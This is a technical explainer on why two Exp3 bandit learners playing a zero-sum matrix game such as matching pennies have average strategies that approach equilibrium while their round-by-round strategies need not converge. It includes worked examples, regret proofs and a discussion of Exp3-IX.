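# Why two Exp3 bandit learners need not converge in a zero-sum matrix game

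## The game, the players' information and four meanings of convergence

Exp3 is a rule for choosing repeatedly from a fixed list of actions when each choice reveals only its own payoff. The name abbreviates "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues designed the rule for a gambler facing several slot machines whose payouts an adversary may set at will, and their paper *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002) is the standard account. Since the rule assumes nothing about where the payoffs come from, two players can each run it against the other in a zero-sum game, where one player's loss is the other's gain. Over many rounds the average of their strategies approaches an equilibrium of the game, but the strategies they play in a given round need not, and in some very simple games they do not.

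### Matching pennies

A zero-sum matrix game has two players, each with a finite list of actions. The row player picks a row of a matrix, the column player simultaneously picks a column, and the entry where they cross is what the row player loses and the column player wins. In matching pennies each player shows heads or tails, and the row player loses 1 if the coins match and 0 otherwise:

| Row player's loss | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
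|---|---|---|
| Row shows heads | 1 | 0 |
| Row shows tails | 0 | 1 |

(In the familiar version the loser hands over a penny, so the entries are +1 and −1. The change of scale affects nobody's best play.)

A player who always shows heads is easy to beat, so it pays to randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and in matching pennies one number describes it: x is the row player's probability of heads and y the column player's. The coins match with probability xy + (1 − x)(1 − y). That is the row player's expected loss, and it rearranges to

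L(x, y) = 1/2 + 2(x − 1/2)(y − 1/2).

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. The only one in this game is x = y = 1/2. If y were above 1/2, the row player would do best to show tails every time. The column player would then want to show tails too, so the row player would switch back to heads, and so on. The equilibrium is interior, meaning that each player gives both actions positive probability.

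The formula also shows that the players have little incentive to stay at this equilibrium. When y = 1/2, the second term vanishes and the row player's expected loss is exactly 1/2 for every x. The row player can move to x = 0.7 without increasing its loss, and it has no incentive to return until the column player moves as well.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that every matrix game has an equilibrium. Write M(P, Q) for the row player's expected loss when the players use mixed strategies P and Q. The theorem states that

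min over P of max over Q of M(P, Q) = max over Q of min over P of M(P, Q).

Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, interpret the two sides of the minimax theorem as two orders of play. The row player must announce its mixture first on the left, and the column player must do so on the right. By the theorem, going first is no disadvantage. Both sides equal the value of the game, which is 1/2 in matching pennies, and strategies that attain them form a Nash equilibrium. A player who knows the matrix can find such a strategy by linear programming. But they point out that the matrix may be unknown or too large, or the opponent may play so badly that another strategy would win more than an equilibrium strategy. Repeated play can get around these problems if the players can learn from it.

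To say how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium, add up what each player could gain by switching to a best response. The sum is the duality gap:

gap(x, y) = max over y′ of L(x, y′) − min over x′ of L(x′, y).

(Subtract and add L(x, y) in the middle and the two gains appear separately.) Neither gain can be negative, so the gap is zero exactly at an equilibrium. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, use the name "exploitability gap" for the same quantity. In matching pennies it has a simple form. Against a given x, the column player's best reply is whichever coin makes the second term of L positive, and it wins 1/2 + |x − 1/2|. Against a given y, the row player can bring its loss down to 1/2 − |y − 1/2|. Subtracting,

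gap(x, y) = |x − 1/2| + |y − 1/2|.

At (0.7, 0.5) the gap is 0.2, because the column player could win 0.7 a round instead of 0.5 by always showing heads, while the row player cannot gain by changing strategy. The largest possible gap is 1, which occurs when neither player randomises.

### Regret and what the players see

A learner in a repeated game does not know the matrix, so it needs a measure of performance that it can apply to its own record. The usual measure is regret, the player's loss minus the loss it would have suffered by repeating the single best action in every round. Suppose the column player shows heads in 60 rounds out of 100. A row player who always showed tails would have lost 40. One who tossed a fair coin each round would have lost about 50, so its regret would be about 10, or 0.1 per round. Regret holds the opponent's moves fixed, so it ignores how the column player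 would have reacted to a hundred tails in a row. A rule is no-regret if its regret per round tends to zero, whatever the opponent does.

Auer and colleagues call this quantity "weak regret" because one could also compare the player with the best *sequence* of actions, which no rule can always match. *Matrix games with bandit feedback* (O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband, 2020) instead measures regret against the value of the game, and by that standard the fair-coin player above has no regret. Regret against the best fixed action is more demanding, so a player who keeps it low also does about as well as the value, or better.

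How a player can learn depends on what it sees after each round. Suppose the column player shows heads with probability y = 0.7. Under full-information feedback against the mixed strategy, the row player learns that its expected loss is 0.7 for heads and 0.3 for tails. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with Optimal No-Regret Learning* (Muthukumar, Phade and Sahai, 2020) calls players with this access "telepathic", which is a fair term because players can't normally observe an opponent's probabilities. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) calls the same access gradient feedback. Under full-information feedback against the sampled action, the row player learns the loss each of its actions would have incurred against the coin the opponent actually showed. With probability 0.7 the losses are 1 for heads and 0 for tails,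 and with probability 0.3 they are reversed. This feedback is correct on average but noisy.

Under bandit feedback, the row player learns only the loss from the coin it showed. In matching pennies, a player who knew the rules could work out which coin the opponent showed, since a loss of 1 means that the coins matched, but Exp3 does not make this inference. Auer and colleagues place Exp3 in an "unknown game", where a player knows neither the payoff functions nor how many opponents it has, and sees only its own payoffs. O'Donoghue and colleagues also include the opponent's action in what they call bandit feedback, so their algorithms can estimate the matrix entry by entry. Results obtained that way do not carry over to players who see less.

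Two Exp3 players are also uncoupled, meaning that each updates from its own actions and payoffs without seeing or communicating with the other. Hart and Mas-Colell use the word in an older, looser sense in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*. They require only that a player's behaviour not depend on the other players' payoff functions, and they prove that no such dynamics can guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium in games generally. Their theorem does not settle the zero-sum case, where a player who knows its own losses also knows the opponent's gains. The stricter sense comes from work such as *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2023), which rules out communication, shared randomness and any observation of the opponent's actions. The stricter sense is also hard to define mathematically.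 Fiegel and colleagues observe that a player could in principle encode messages in its choice of strategies, since those choices affect the other player's losses. Their proof uses a narrower condition, that one player's sampled actions stay hidden.

### Four meanings of convergence

Let xₜ and yₜ be the strategies in round t, and x̄ₜ and ȳₜ their averages over rounds 1 to t. The pair (xₜ, yₜ) is the iterate of round t. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games...*, distinguish four things one might want to see tend to zero as t grows:

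| Kind of convergence | Quantity that tends to zero |
|---|---|
| Average-iterate | gap(x̄ₜ, ȳₜ) |
| Random-iterate | [gap(x₁, y₁) + … + gap(xₜ, yₜ)] / t |
| Best-iterate | the smallest of gap(x₁, y₁), …, gap(xₜ, yₜ) |
| Last-iterate | gap(xₜ, yₜ) |

Random-iterate convergence is so named because the mean gap is the expected gap in a past round picked at random. Last-iterate convergence implies it, because if the gaps tend to zero, so does their mean. The converse is false. For example, if both players play the equilibrium except in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, when the row player shows heads for certain, the mean gap tends to zero but the gap is 1/2 in each of those rounds. Random-iterate convergence implies best-iterate convergence, since the smallest gap cannot exceed the mean. It also implies average-iterate convergence, because the gap is a maximum of expressions linear in the two strategies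 and is therefore convex, so the gap of the averages is at most the average of the gaps.

Nothing runs the other way from average-iterate convergence. Suppose the two players repeat these four rounds for ever:

(0.7, 0.5), (0.5, 0.7), (0.3, 0.5), (0.5, 0.3).

This is the order we would expect if each player moves to improve its own payoff. When the row player leans towards heads, the column player moves towards heads to match. The row player then moves towards tails, and the column player follows. Over each complete cycle both strategies average exactly 1/2, and an unfinished cycle adds at most 0.4 to the total deviation, so the gap of the average strategies after t rounds is at most 0.4/t. The gap in every round is 0.2. The average iterates therefore converge, while the last-iterate, best-iterate and random-iterate gaps all stay at 0.2.

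These players also have almost no regret. In each round one of them is at 1/2, so the row player's expected loss is always 1/2. Always playing the better fixed action would have reduced its total loss by the absolute value of the sum of the deviations y − 1/2. That sum repeats the cycle 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0, so the row player's expected regret never exceeds 0.2, however long the game lasts. The same is true of the column player. Despite this low regret, an opponent who knew the current round of the cycle could beat one of them in expectation in every round.

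Dynamic regret, which compares a player with the best action for each separate round, does register the cycle. Hait and colleagues note that the two players' dynamic regrets add up to the sum of the gaps, so random-iterate convergence amounts to low combined dynamic regret. No rule can guarantee a player low dynamic regret against an arbitrary opponent, so the guarantee that makes Exp3 attractive does not extend to dynamic regret.

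Best-iterate convergence can hold trivially. Exp3 starts by giving every action the same probability, which is the equilibrium in matching pennies, so the smallest gap so far is zero from round 1 onwards, whatever the players do later. The 2023 paper by Cai and colleagues uses "best-iterate" differently, for the mean gap, which is the random-iterate measure in the table above.

Last-iterate results also differ in when the guarantee holds and how it handles randomness. An anytime guarantee bounds the gap in every round, whereas some results bound it only in a final round T that the players fix in advance. Cai and colleagues explain in the 2025 paper that the second kind is much weaker, because the players could run any no-regret rule for T − 1 rounds and then play their average strategies in round T. The strategies xₜ and yₜ are random because they depend on earlier random draws, so a theorem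 may bound the gap in expectation, with high probability, or along almost every possible history.

Average-iterate convergence may be enough for someone who only wants to solve the game, since averaging two short lists of probabilities takes almost no computation. However, Fiegel and colleagues note that when a neural network represents the strategy, it is not clear how to compute the average. The average is also irrelevant to anyone who has to face these players in a given round or predict what they will do in it.

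When two players each run Exp3, both have low regret and their average strategies approach equilibrium. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) gives the rate as √((m + n)/T), up to logarithmic factors, for a game with m rows and n columns after T rounds. The four-round cycle shows that neither fact determines whether the strategies themselves converge. In a table of learning algorithms, Cai and colleagues (2023) list "EXP3 vs. EXP3" as uncoupled but not convergent. O'Donoghue and colleagues simulated this pairing in rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium gives each action probability 1/3, for 1,000 rounds with 100 random seeds. The distance from equilibrium levelled off at a constant, and the two players oscillated around the equilibrium together, each sometimes winning and sometimes losing. However, 1,000 rounds are not enough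 to distinguish permanent oscillation from very slow convergence.

*Games played by Exponential Weights Algorithms* (2024) rules out convergence in games like matching pennies for exponential weights with a constant learning rate (the number that scales how far one round's payoff moves the strategy). The theorem does not cover the simulation by O'Donoghue and colleagues, in which the learning rate shrinks over time. Strategies that fail to converge might circle the equilibrium at a steady distance, spiral out until the players hardly randomise at all, or jitter about the equilibrium without settling. Which of these happens depends on how Exp3 turns one observed loss into a change of strategy.

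## How Exp3 chooses and learns

Exp3 adapts an older rule, multiplicative weights, to bandit feedback, where a player sees only the payoff of the action it played. Under multiplicative weights, a player keeps a weight for each action, multiplies it every round by an exponential of that action's payoff, and plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. The player therefore needs full-information feedback, meaning the payoff of every action in every round. Exp3 starts from Hedge, Freund and Schapire's version of this rule, and substitutes estimates for the payoffs the player doesn't see.

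### The rule

Auer and colleagues state the rule for gains between 0 and 1. The player has K actions, whose weights w₁, …, w_K all start at 1, and chooses a number γ between 0 and 1. In each round it takes four steps:

1. It adds up the weights to get W and gives action i the probability pᵢ = (1 − γ)wᵢ/W + γ/K.
2. It draws an action from these probabilities and receives that action's gain.
3. It estimates the gain of the action it played as the gain divided by that action's probability, and the gain of every other action as 0.
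4. It multiplies each weight wᵢ by exp(γĝᵢ/K), where ĝᵢ is the estimate from step 3.

With probability γ, the player ignores its weights and picks an action uniformly at random. The same γ sets the learning rate in step 4, which is γ/K. Auer and colleagues add the random picks because a player might otherwise drop a good action after a few poor gains and never find out that its gains had improved.

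*Gambling in a rigged casino* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 1995) gives an earlier version, which runs Hedge as a subroutine on estimates scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Hedge there raises 1 + α to the power of each action's total. This matches the rule above when 1 + α = e. But the 1995 paper tunes α and γ separately, and its proof uses only the range of the scaled estimates, which gives a regret bound of order T^(2/3) over T rounds. The 2002 proof averages the squares of the estimates and gets a bound of 2.63√(TK ln K). With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the old bound is about 1,230 and the new one about 310.

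For matching pennies it is easier to work with losses. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, give a loss version that also leaves out the uniform exploration:

pᵢ = wᵢ/W,  ℓ̂ᵢ = ℓᵢ/pᵢ if the player chose i and 0 otherwise,  new wᵢ = wᵢ exp(−ηℓ̂ᵢ).

Here ℓᵢ is the loss of action i and η is the learning rate. The example and the proof below use this version.

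### Estimating unseen payoffs

Dividing by the probability is called importance weighting. The estimate for action i equals ℓᵢ/pᵢ with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, so its average is pᵢ × ℓᵢ/pᵢ = ℓᵢ. The estimate is therefore unbiased for every action with positive probability, even though the player observes only one loss per round.

The price is variance. The average of the squared estimate is pᵢ × (ℓᵢ/pᵢ)² = ℓᵢ²/pᵢ, and subtracting the square of the mean leaves

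variance of ℓ̂ᵢ = ℓᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ.

If an action's loss is 1 and the player chooses it with probability 1/2, the loss estimate is 2 when the player chooses the action and 0 otherwise, and its variance is 1. If the probability is 1/100, the estimate is 100 or 0 and its variance is 99.

Both versions estimate 0 for an action the player did not take, but 0 is the best possible loss and the worst possible gain. A player using losses changes its strategy only after a nonzero loss, and shifts away from the action it took. A player using gains changes its strategy only after a nonzero gain, and shifts towards that action. In matching pennies, if we count the column player's loss as 1 minus its win, exactly one player loses 1 in each round, so exactly one player changes its strategy. If both show heads and the row player loses, the loss version shifts the row player towards tails and leaves the column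 player's strategy unchanged. The gain version shifts the column player towards heads and leaves the row player's strategy unchanged (apart from any uniform exploration, which does not depend on the result).

### Three rounds of matching pennies

Let two players run the loss version with η = 0.5, starting from x = y = 0.5. That is close to the 0.48 that the regret bound below recommends for a game of three rounds. Suppose the coins fall like this:

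| Round | x | y | Row shows | Column shows | Who loses | Estimated loss of heads, for the loser | x and y afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | heads | heads | row | 1/0.500 = 2.00 | 0.269, 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.269 | 0.500 | tails | heads | column | 1/0.500 = 2.00 | 0.269, 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.269 | 0.269 | heads | heads | row | 1/0.269 = 3.72 | 0.054, 0.269 |

In round 1 the coins match and the row player loses 1. Its weight for heads falls from 1 to exp(−0.5 × 2) = 0.368, while its weight for tails stays at 1, so x becomes 0.368/1.368 = 0.269. The column player has lost nothing and stays at 0.5. In round 2 the coins differ, so the column player loses and updates its weights by the same calculation.

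In round 3 the row player shows heads, which had a probability of only 27%, and loses again. Because heads was unlikely, the estimated loss is larger. The weight for heads falls to 0.368 × exp(−0.5 × 3.72) = 0.057, and x drops to 0.057/1.057 = 0.054. At that probability the row player will show heads about once in 18 rounds.

If both players had shown tails in round 3, which was the most likely outcome, the row player would also have lost 1. The estimated loss for tails would have been 1/0.731 = 1.37, the weight for tails would have fallen to 0.505, and x would have risen to 0.422. The same loss therefore moves x down by 0.21 if the row player drew heads and up by 0.15 if the row player drew tails.

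The duality gap rises from 0 to 0.231, 0.462 and then 0.677. Both players began at the equilibrium, and the row player left it only because it reacted to a single pair of coins. Over many rounds, noise of this kind pushes the strategies away from the equilibrium. The steps here are unusually large. With the learning rate derived from the bound for 10,000 rounds, about 0.0083, round 1 would have moved x only from 0.5 to 0.496.

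### Why the regret stays small

Exp3 has low regret even though these estimates are noisy. The proof uses the total weight W(t) at the start of round t as a potential function, with W(1) = K. The total weight is small only if every action has a large estimated loss, and it shrinks by an amount that depends on the player's own loss.

**The total weight shrinks as the player loses.** Since pᵢ = wᵢ/W, one round changes the total by the factor

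W(t+1)/W(t) = Σᵢ pᵢ exp(−ηℓ̂ᵢ).

For any z ≥ 0, e^(−z) ≤ 1 − z + z²/2. The factor is therefore at most 1 − η Σᵢ pᵢℓ̂ᵢ + (η²/2) Σᵢ pᵢℓ̂ᵢ². Only the action the player took has a non-zero estimate, and multiplying that estimate by its probability gives back the observed loss. So Σᵢ pᵢℓ̂ᵢ is exactly what the player lost in round t. Call the other sum S(t) = Σᵢ pᵢℓ̂ᵢ². Using ln(1 + u) ≤ u and adding up the T rounds,

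ln W(T+1) − ln K ≤ −η × (player's total loss) + (η²/2) Σₜ S(t).

**The total weight is at least the weight of any one action.** Pick an action k, and let L̂ₖ be the sum of its estimated losses. Its final weight is exp(−ηL̂ₖ), so ln W(T+1) ≥ −ηL̂ₖ. Putting the two inequalities together and dividing by η,

player's total loss − L̂ₖ ≤ (ln K)/η + (η/2) Σₜ S(t).

Nothing random has entered yet. This inequality holds for every possible sequence of losses and draws.

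**Averaging over the player's own draws removes the estimates.** The estimates are unbiased, so L̂ₖ averages to the true total loss of action k. Given the past, the player draws action i with probability pᵢ, and S(t) is then ℓᵢ²/pᵢ. The average of S(t) is Σᵢ ℓᵢ², which is at most K. Hence

expected regret against action k ≤ (ln K)/η + ηKT/2.

The first term falls as η grows and the second rises. They are equal at η = √(2 ln K/(KT)), where their sum is √(2TK ln K). In matching pennies over 10,000 rounds, this is about 167, or less than 0.017 per round.

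A rare action's loss estimate has high variance, but this does little damage to the bound because S(t) weights each squared estimate by pᵢ. Each action therefore adds at most 1 to S(t) on average. If the player saw every loss, S(t) could not exceed 1 in total, and the same proof would give a regret bound of √(2T ln K). Bandit feedback thus increases the bound by a factor of √K. Most of this increase is unavoidable, since Auer and colleagues show that for any algorithm, and any T at least as large as K, some choice of payoffs forces an expected regret of at least √(KT)/20.

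The proof averages only over the player's own draw, so it assumes nothing about how the opponent chooses except that the losses of round t do not depend on that draw. Simultaneous moves guarantee this. The opponent may know the player's algorithm, react to every earlier round, or run Exp3 as well. If both players run Exp3, their regret bounds together imply that their average play comes close to equilibrium.

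The bound compares the player with each action k separately, on average over all runs. When the opponent reacts to the player's actions, as in a game, the action that looks best in hindsight can differ from run to run, and the regret against that action may be larger. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call the quantity in the proof the pseudo-regret and point out that a bound on it does not bound the expected regret.

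### Exploration and the learning rate

"Exp3" can mean several rules, and they do not behave identically in games.

| Version | Probability of action i | Estimate for the action played | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (gains) | (1 − γ)wᵢ/W + γ/K | gain/pᵢ | 2.63√(TK ln K) in expectation, T known in advance |
| Losses, fixed rate | wᵢ/W | loss/pᵢ | √(2TK ln K) in expectation, T known in advance |
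| Losses, decreasing rate | wᵢ/W | loss/pᵢ | 2√(TK ln K) in expectation, for every T |
| Exp3-IX | wᵢ/W | loss/(pᵢ + γ) | holds with high probability |

The original proof needs explicit exploration because it works with gains, which make the exponent in the update positive. The inequality that replaces the loss version's e^(−z) ≤ 1 − z + z²/2 holds only for exponents up to 1. Mixing in the uniform distribution keeps every pᵢ above γ/K, which keeps γĝᵢ/K below 1. The loss version's inequality always holds because its exponent is negative. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi credit Gilles Stoltz with noticing, in 2005, that Exp3 can do without the mixing. The loss version also explores to some extent by itself, because an unplayed action's estimated loss stays the same while the played actions keep accumulating losses. In a game, however, explicit exploration changes the strategies by preventing either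 player from lowering an action's probability below γ/K.

The fixed learning rate depends on T, so the player must know how long the game will last. Auer and colleagues avoid this with Exp3.1, which runs Exp3 with a guess at the best action's total gain and starts again with a guess four times as large when the estimates outgrow it. Each restart sets all the weights back to 1, so the player's strategy jumps back to uniform. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi instead let the rate fall smoothly, as ηₜ = √(ln K/(tK)), and compute each new strategy from the total estimated losses:

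pᵢ(t+1) is proportional to exp(−ηₜ × total estimated loss of i up to round t).

With a constant rate, this is the same as multiplying the weights round by round. With a falling rate, the rules differ because each new ηₜ rescales all the past estimated losses. In the example, the row player's total estimated loss for heads after round 1 is 2 and η₁ = 0.589, so x = 0.236. In round 2 it loses nothing, but η₂ = 0.416, so x moves back to 0.303. With a constant rate, x would not have moved. The falling rate pulls strategies slightly back towards uniform play in every round, though the pull weakens as the rate changes more slowly.

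### Exp3-IX

A bound on expected regret still allows high regret in some runs. For the original rule with γ of order 1/√T, the variance of one estimate can reach order √T, which adds up to T^(3/2) over the game, so Auer and colleagues estimate that the regret in a given run might be as large as T^(3/4). Without explicit exploration, some sequences of losses make the regret proportional to T with a fixed positive probability, and the average stays low only because other runs have negative regret.

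The first remedy was Exp3.P, in which Auer and colleagues add a bonus for rarely played actions to the estimated gains and keep the uniform exploration. Kocák, Neu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient learning by implicit exploration in bandit problems with side observations*, a conference paper of 2014 that they have since reposted, found a simpler one. They were studying a player who sometimes also sees the losses of actions it did not take. In the plain bandit case their estimate for the action played is

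ℓ̃ᵢ = ℓᵢ/(pᵢ + γ),

and 0 for the others. Here γ is a small constant in the denominator and no longer a probability of exploring. They call the method implicit exploration, hence "IX", and describe it as "merely pretending to explore".

The new estimate is biased. Its average is ℓᵢpᵢ/(pᵢ + γ), which is below ℓᵢ, and furthest below for the rarest actions. Kocák and colleagues explain why this is harmless. For a fixed action in the comparison, the proof only needs the estimated total not to be far above the true total, so it allows an estimate that is too low on average. The estimate of the player's own loss is also too low, by exactly γ Σᵢ ℓ̃ᵢ in each round, but this adds up to at most about γKT over the whole game, which is again of order √T when γ is of order 1/√T.

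Neu (2015), in *Explore no more*, turned this into a bound that holds in almost every run. The key step is short. Since losses are at most 1, an elementary inequality gives ℓ̃ᵢ ≤ ln(1 + 2γℓ̂ᵢ)/(2γ), where ℓ̂ᵢ is the old unbiased estimate. So exp(2γℓ̃ᵢ) is at most 1 + 2γℓ̂ᵢ, whose average is 1 + 2γℓᵢ, and that in turn is at most exp(2γℓᵢ). Multiplying over the rounds, the quantity

exp(2γ × (estimated total − true total))

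has expectation at most 1 for each action. Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity with mean at most 1 exceeds c with probability at most 1/c) then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no action's estimated total exceeds its true total by more than ln(K/δ)/(2γ). The ordinary estimate has no such guarantee, because a single draw of a rare action can add an enormous amount to its total.

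With η = 2γ = √(2 ln K/(KT)), Neu proves that the regret is at most

2√(2KT ln K) + (√(2KT/ln K) + 1) ln(2/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. This is a bound on the actual regret against the best action in hindsight, so the catch about reactive opponents disappears. For matching pennies over 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, it comes to about 1,610, or 0.16 per round, which is ten times the bound on the expected regret. A version with decreasing ηₜ = 2γₜ = √(ln K/(Kt)) needs no advance knowledge of T, and its two main terms are larger by a factor of √2, or about 1.4.

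Neu also compared Exp3, Exp3.P and Exp3-IX on a ten-action problem lasting a million rounds, in which one action is best for the first half and another is much better in the second. Over 50 runs with a wide range of learning rates, Exp3-IX had much lower regret than Exp3.P, and it was far less sensitive than Exp3 to the choice of rate after the losses shifted. In several of the experiments, the IX algorithms still drew every action roughly √T times, although the rule does not require it.

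Implicit exploration with γ = η/2 = 0.25 makes the steps smaller, but the players still leave the equilibrium in the first round. In the three rounds of matching pennies above, with the same coins, it lowers the row player's estimated loss for heads from 2.00 to 1.33 in round 1 and from 3.72 to 1.70 in round 3. The row player's probability of heads ends at 0.18 instead of 0.054, and the duality gap after the third round is 0.48 instead of 0.68.

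## Why the average of their play approaches equilibrium

Each Exp3 player's rule keeps that player's regret low without reference to equilibrium, but adding the two players' regrets together shows why their average strategies come close to an equilibrium. The usual source for this argument is Freund and Schapire's *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999). Kozuno, Munos and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Partially Observable Markov Games...*, call it a folklore theorem and prove it for games in which the players move several times and see only part of the situation.

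### From two regrets to one gap

Let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of the strategies played in rounds 1 to T. Measured on expected losses, the row player's regret is

R_row = Σₜ L(xₜ, yₜ) − min over x of Σₜ L(x, yₜ),

and the column player, who wants L to be large, has regret

R_col = max over y of Σₜ L(xₜ, y) − Σₜ L(xₜ, yₜ).

Now add them. The sum Σₜ L(xₜ, yₜ) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels:

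R_row + R_col = max over y of Σₜ L(xₜ, y) − min over x of Σₜ L(x, yₜ).

This step uses the zero-sum property, since the two sums cancel only because the row player loses exactly what the column player wins. The next step uses linearity. For a fixed y, L(x, y) is linear in x, so adding up L(xₜ, y) over T rounds gives T × L(x̄, y). In the same way, the L(x, yₜ) add up to T × L(x, ȳ). Therefore

R_row + R_col = T × [max over y of L(x̄, y) − min over x of L(x, ȳ)] = T × gap(x̄, ȳ).

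The gap of the average strategies is the sum of the two regrets divided by T, so upper bounds on the regrets give an upper bound on the gap.

The three rounds of matching pennies played with η = 0.5 provide a check. The strategies were (0.5, 0.5), (0.269, 0.5) and (0.269, 0.269), so the row player's expected losses were 0.5, 0.5 and 0.607, or 1.607 in total. It would have lost 1.269 by always showing heads, so its regret is 0.338. The column player won 1.607 and could have won 1.962 by always showing tails, so its regret is 0.355. The sum of the two regrets, divided by the three rounds, is 0.231. This matches the gap of the average strategies, x̄ = 0.346 and ȳ = 0.423, whose distances from 1/2 also add up to 0.231. The strategies of round 3 had a gap of 0.462, twice as large.

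The identity also yields von Neumann's minimax theorem. The min over x of the max over y of L(x, y) is at most the max over y of L(x̄, y), which equals the min over x of L(x, ȳ) plus the gap. The min over x of L(x, ȳ) is at most the max over y of the min over x of L(x, y), so the min-max value is at most the max-min value plus the gap. If both players use a no-regret rule, the gap tends to zero, so the min-max value cannot exceed the max-min value. The opposite inequality holds because each player does at least as well moving second as moving first.

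When players move more than once, averaging the probabilities of each move separately can give the wrong strategy, because the payoff isn't linear in those probabilities. Suppose a player in a card game first decides whether to enter and then whether to bet. In round 1 it enters with probability 0.9 and then always bets, and in round 2 it enters with probability 0.1 and then never bets. The two betting probabilities average 0.5, but betting half the time after entering is not the average of the two strategies. The payoff is linear in the probability of the whole sequence "enter, then bet", which averages 0.45. The probability of entering averages 0.5, so the correct probability of betting after entering is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. Kozuno and colleagues therefore weight each round's choice by the probability that the player's own earlier moves led to that decision.

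### Regret in a single run

If each player's regret is of order √T, the gap of the averages is of order √T/T = T^(−1/2). For two actions and T = 10,000, Exp3's basic regret bound is about 167 per player. Dividing the sum of the two bounds by T, which gives 0.033, does not bound the gap, because the basic bound concerns a different kind of regret.

That bound holds on average over all runs, against an action fixed in advance. The gap, however, compares each player with its best reply to the average strategy the opponent actually played.

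In matching pennies, the two players' expected regrets can sum to zero even when their average strategies have a positive gap in every run. Swapping the names of heads and tails for both players changes neither the game nor the loss version of Exp3, so, averaged over all runs, each player shows heads with probability 1/2 in every round. Always showing heads would therefore give the row player an expected total loss of T/2, as would always showing tails. The row player's expected regret against either action is its expected total loss minus T/2, and the column player's is T/2 minus the row player's expected total loss. These sum to zero for every T. But exactly one player changes its strategy after round 1, so with η = 0.5 the average strategies over two rounds have a gap of 0.116 in every possible run.

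The basic bound controls the gap of the strategies averaged over both rounds and all possible runs. In matching pennies, this average is (1/2, 1/2) by symmetry, whether or not the players learn anything.

The difference can be large for a single learner. In *On First-Order Bounds, Variance and Gap-Dependent Bounds for Adversarial Bandits*, Pogodin and Lattimore (2019) prove that the variance of the regret is typically of order T² for a wide class of rules that use the plain importance-weighted estimate, including Exp3. This is the largest order possible when losses lie between 0 and 1. A typical deviation is then a fixed fraction of T, so it does not disappear when divided by T. They suspect that few people appreciate how severe the problem is.

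One unlucky draw can add a lot to the regret. Suppose x has fallen to 0.001, the row player shows heads, and the coins match. The estimated loss of heads jumps by 1,000. The row player now shows tails almost every time, so the estimated loss of tails rises by only about 1 each time it loses. If the column player moves to tails, the row player has to lose about 1,000 more times before its estimates are back where they were, although heads would have had zero loss in all of those rounds. In a game of 10,000 rounds, this one draw adds about 0.1 to the regret per round.

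It is less clear whether this can stop the averages converging when *both* players run Exp3. Pogodin and Lattimore's result covers one learner facing losses fixed beforehand, whereas an Exp3 opponent reacts. Fiegel and colleagues state that unbiased estimates used alone prevent convergence "even in average", and cite Kozuno and colleagues, but that paper does not prove this. Kozuno and colleagues say that implicit exploration keeps the variance of the estimates from becoming too large, and that an earlier method with a similar rate had a guarantee only in expectation. Daskalakis, Frongillo and colleagues conclude the opposite in *On Learning Algorithms for Nash Equilibria*, arguing that a bandit rule without uniform exploration has low expected regret and so its average play converges in zero-sum games. That inference overlooks the difference between expected regret and regret in a single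 run, so the identity does not settle the question for the plain rule. The original Exp3 has a stronger case for convergence because its uniform exploration limits the size of the estimates. If its regret in a bad run is of order T^(3/4), as Auer and colleagues estimated, the gap still shrinks, though only at a rate of T^(−1/4).

Exp3-IX fixes this problem. Its estimate for a rare action cannot exceed 1/γ, which is about 240 with the standard setting for two actions and 10,000 rounds, so the jump of 1,000 above would be about 194. More importantly, its regret bound holds in almost every run and against the best action in hindsight, which is the comparison needed to bound the gap.

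With the bound of about 1,610 per player, which each player meets with probability at least 99%, the gap is at most 0.32 with probability at least 98%. Neu gives a smaller regret bound for players who choose δ, the permitted probability of failure, beforehand and tune their parameters to it. That bound is 2√(2KT ln(K/δ)), or about 921 for δ = 0.01, which makes the gap at most 0.18. For two actions and δ = 0.01, the bound on the gap is 18.4/√T, so the players need about 3.4 million rounds to guarantee a gap of 0.01. These are worst-case figures, and the actual gap may be much smaller.

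Strictly, Neu's bound counts the losses from the coins actually shown, so it controls the gap of the *frequencies* of heads. The identity also holds for these frequencies. In the three-round example, the row player showed heads twice and the column player three times, so the gap is 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3. The row player's regret was 2 and the column player's was 0, and their sum divided by the three rounds is also 2/3. Over 10,000 rounds, the frequencies and the average strategies hardly differ. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which bounds how far a sum of random draws strays from the sum of its conditional means, each player's frequency of heads is within 0.016 of its average probability of heads with 99% probability.

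Players who do not know T in advance can let the learning rate fall as 1/√t. Fiegel and colleagues note that when two Exp3-IX players do this, the gap of their average strategies is still of order t^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, after any number of rounds t.

### When the game is not zero-sum

Cai and colleagues prove that the same cancellation occurs with more than two players, in networks of two-player games where each player uses one strategy against all its neighbours and all players' payoffs add up to zero. If the payoffs don't add up to zero, low regret no longer guarantees that the average strategies approach equilibrium.

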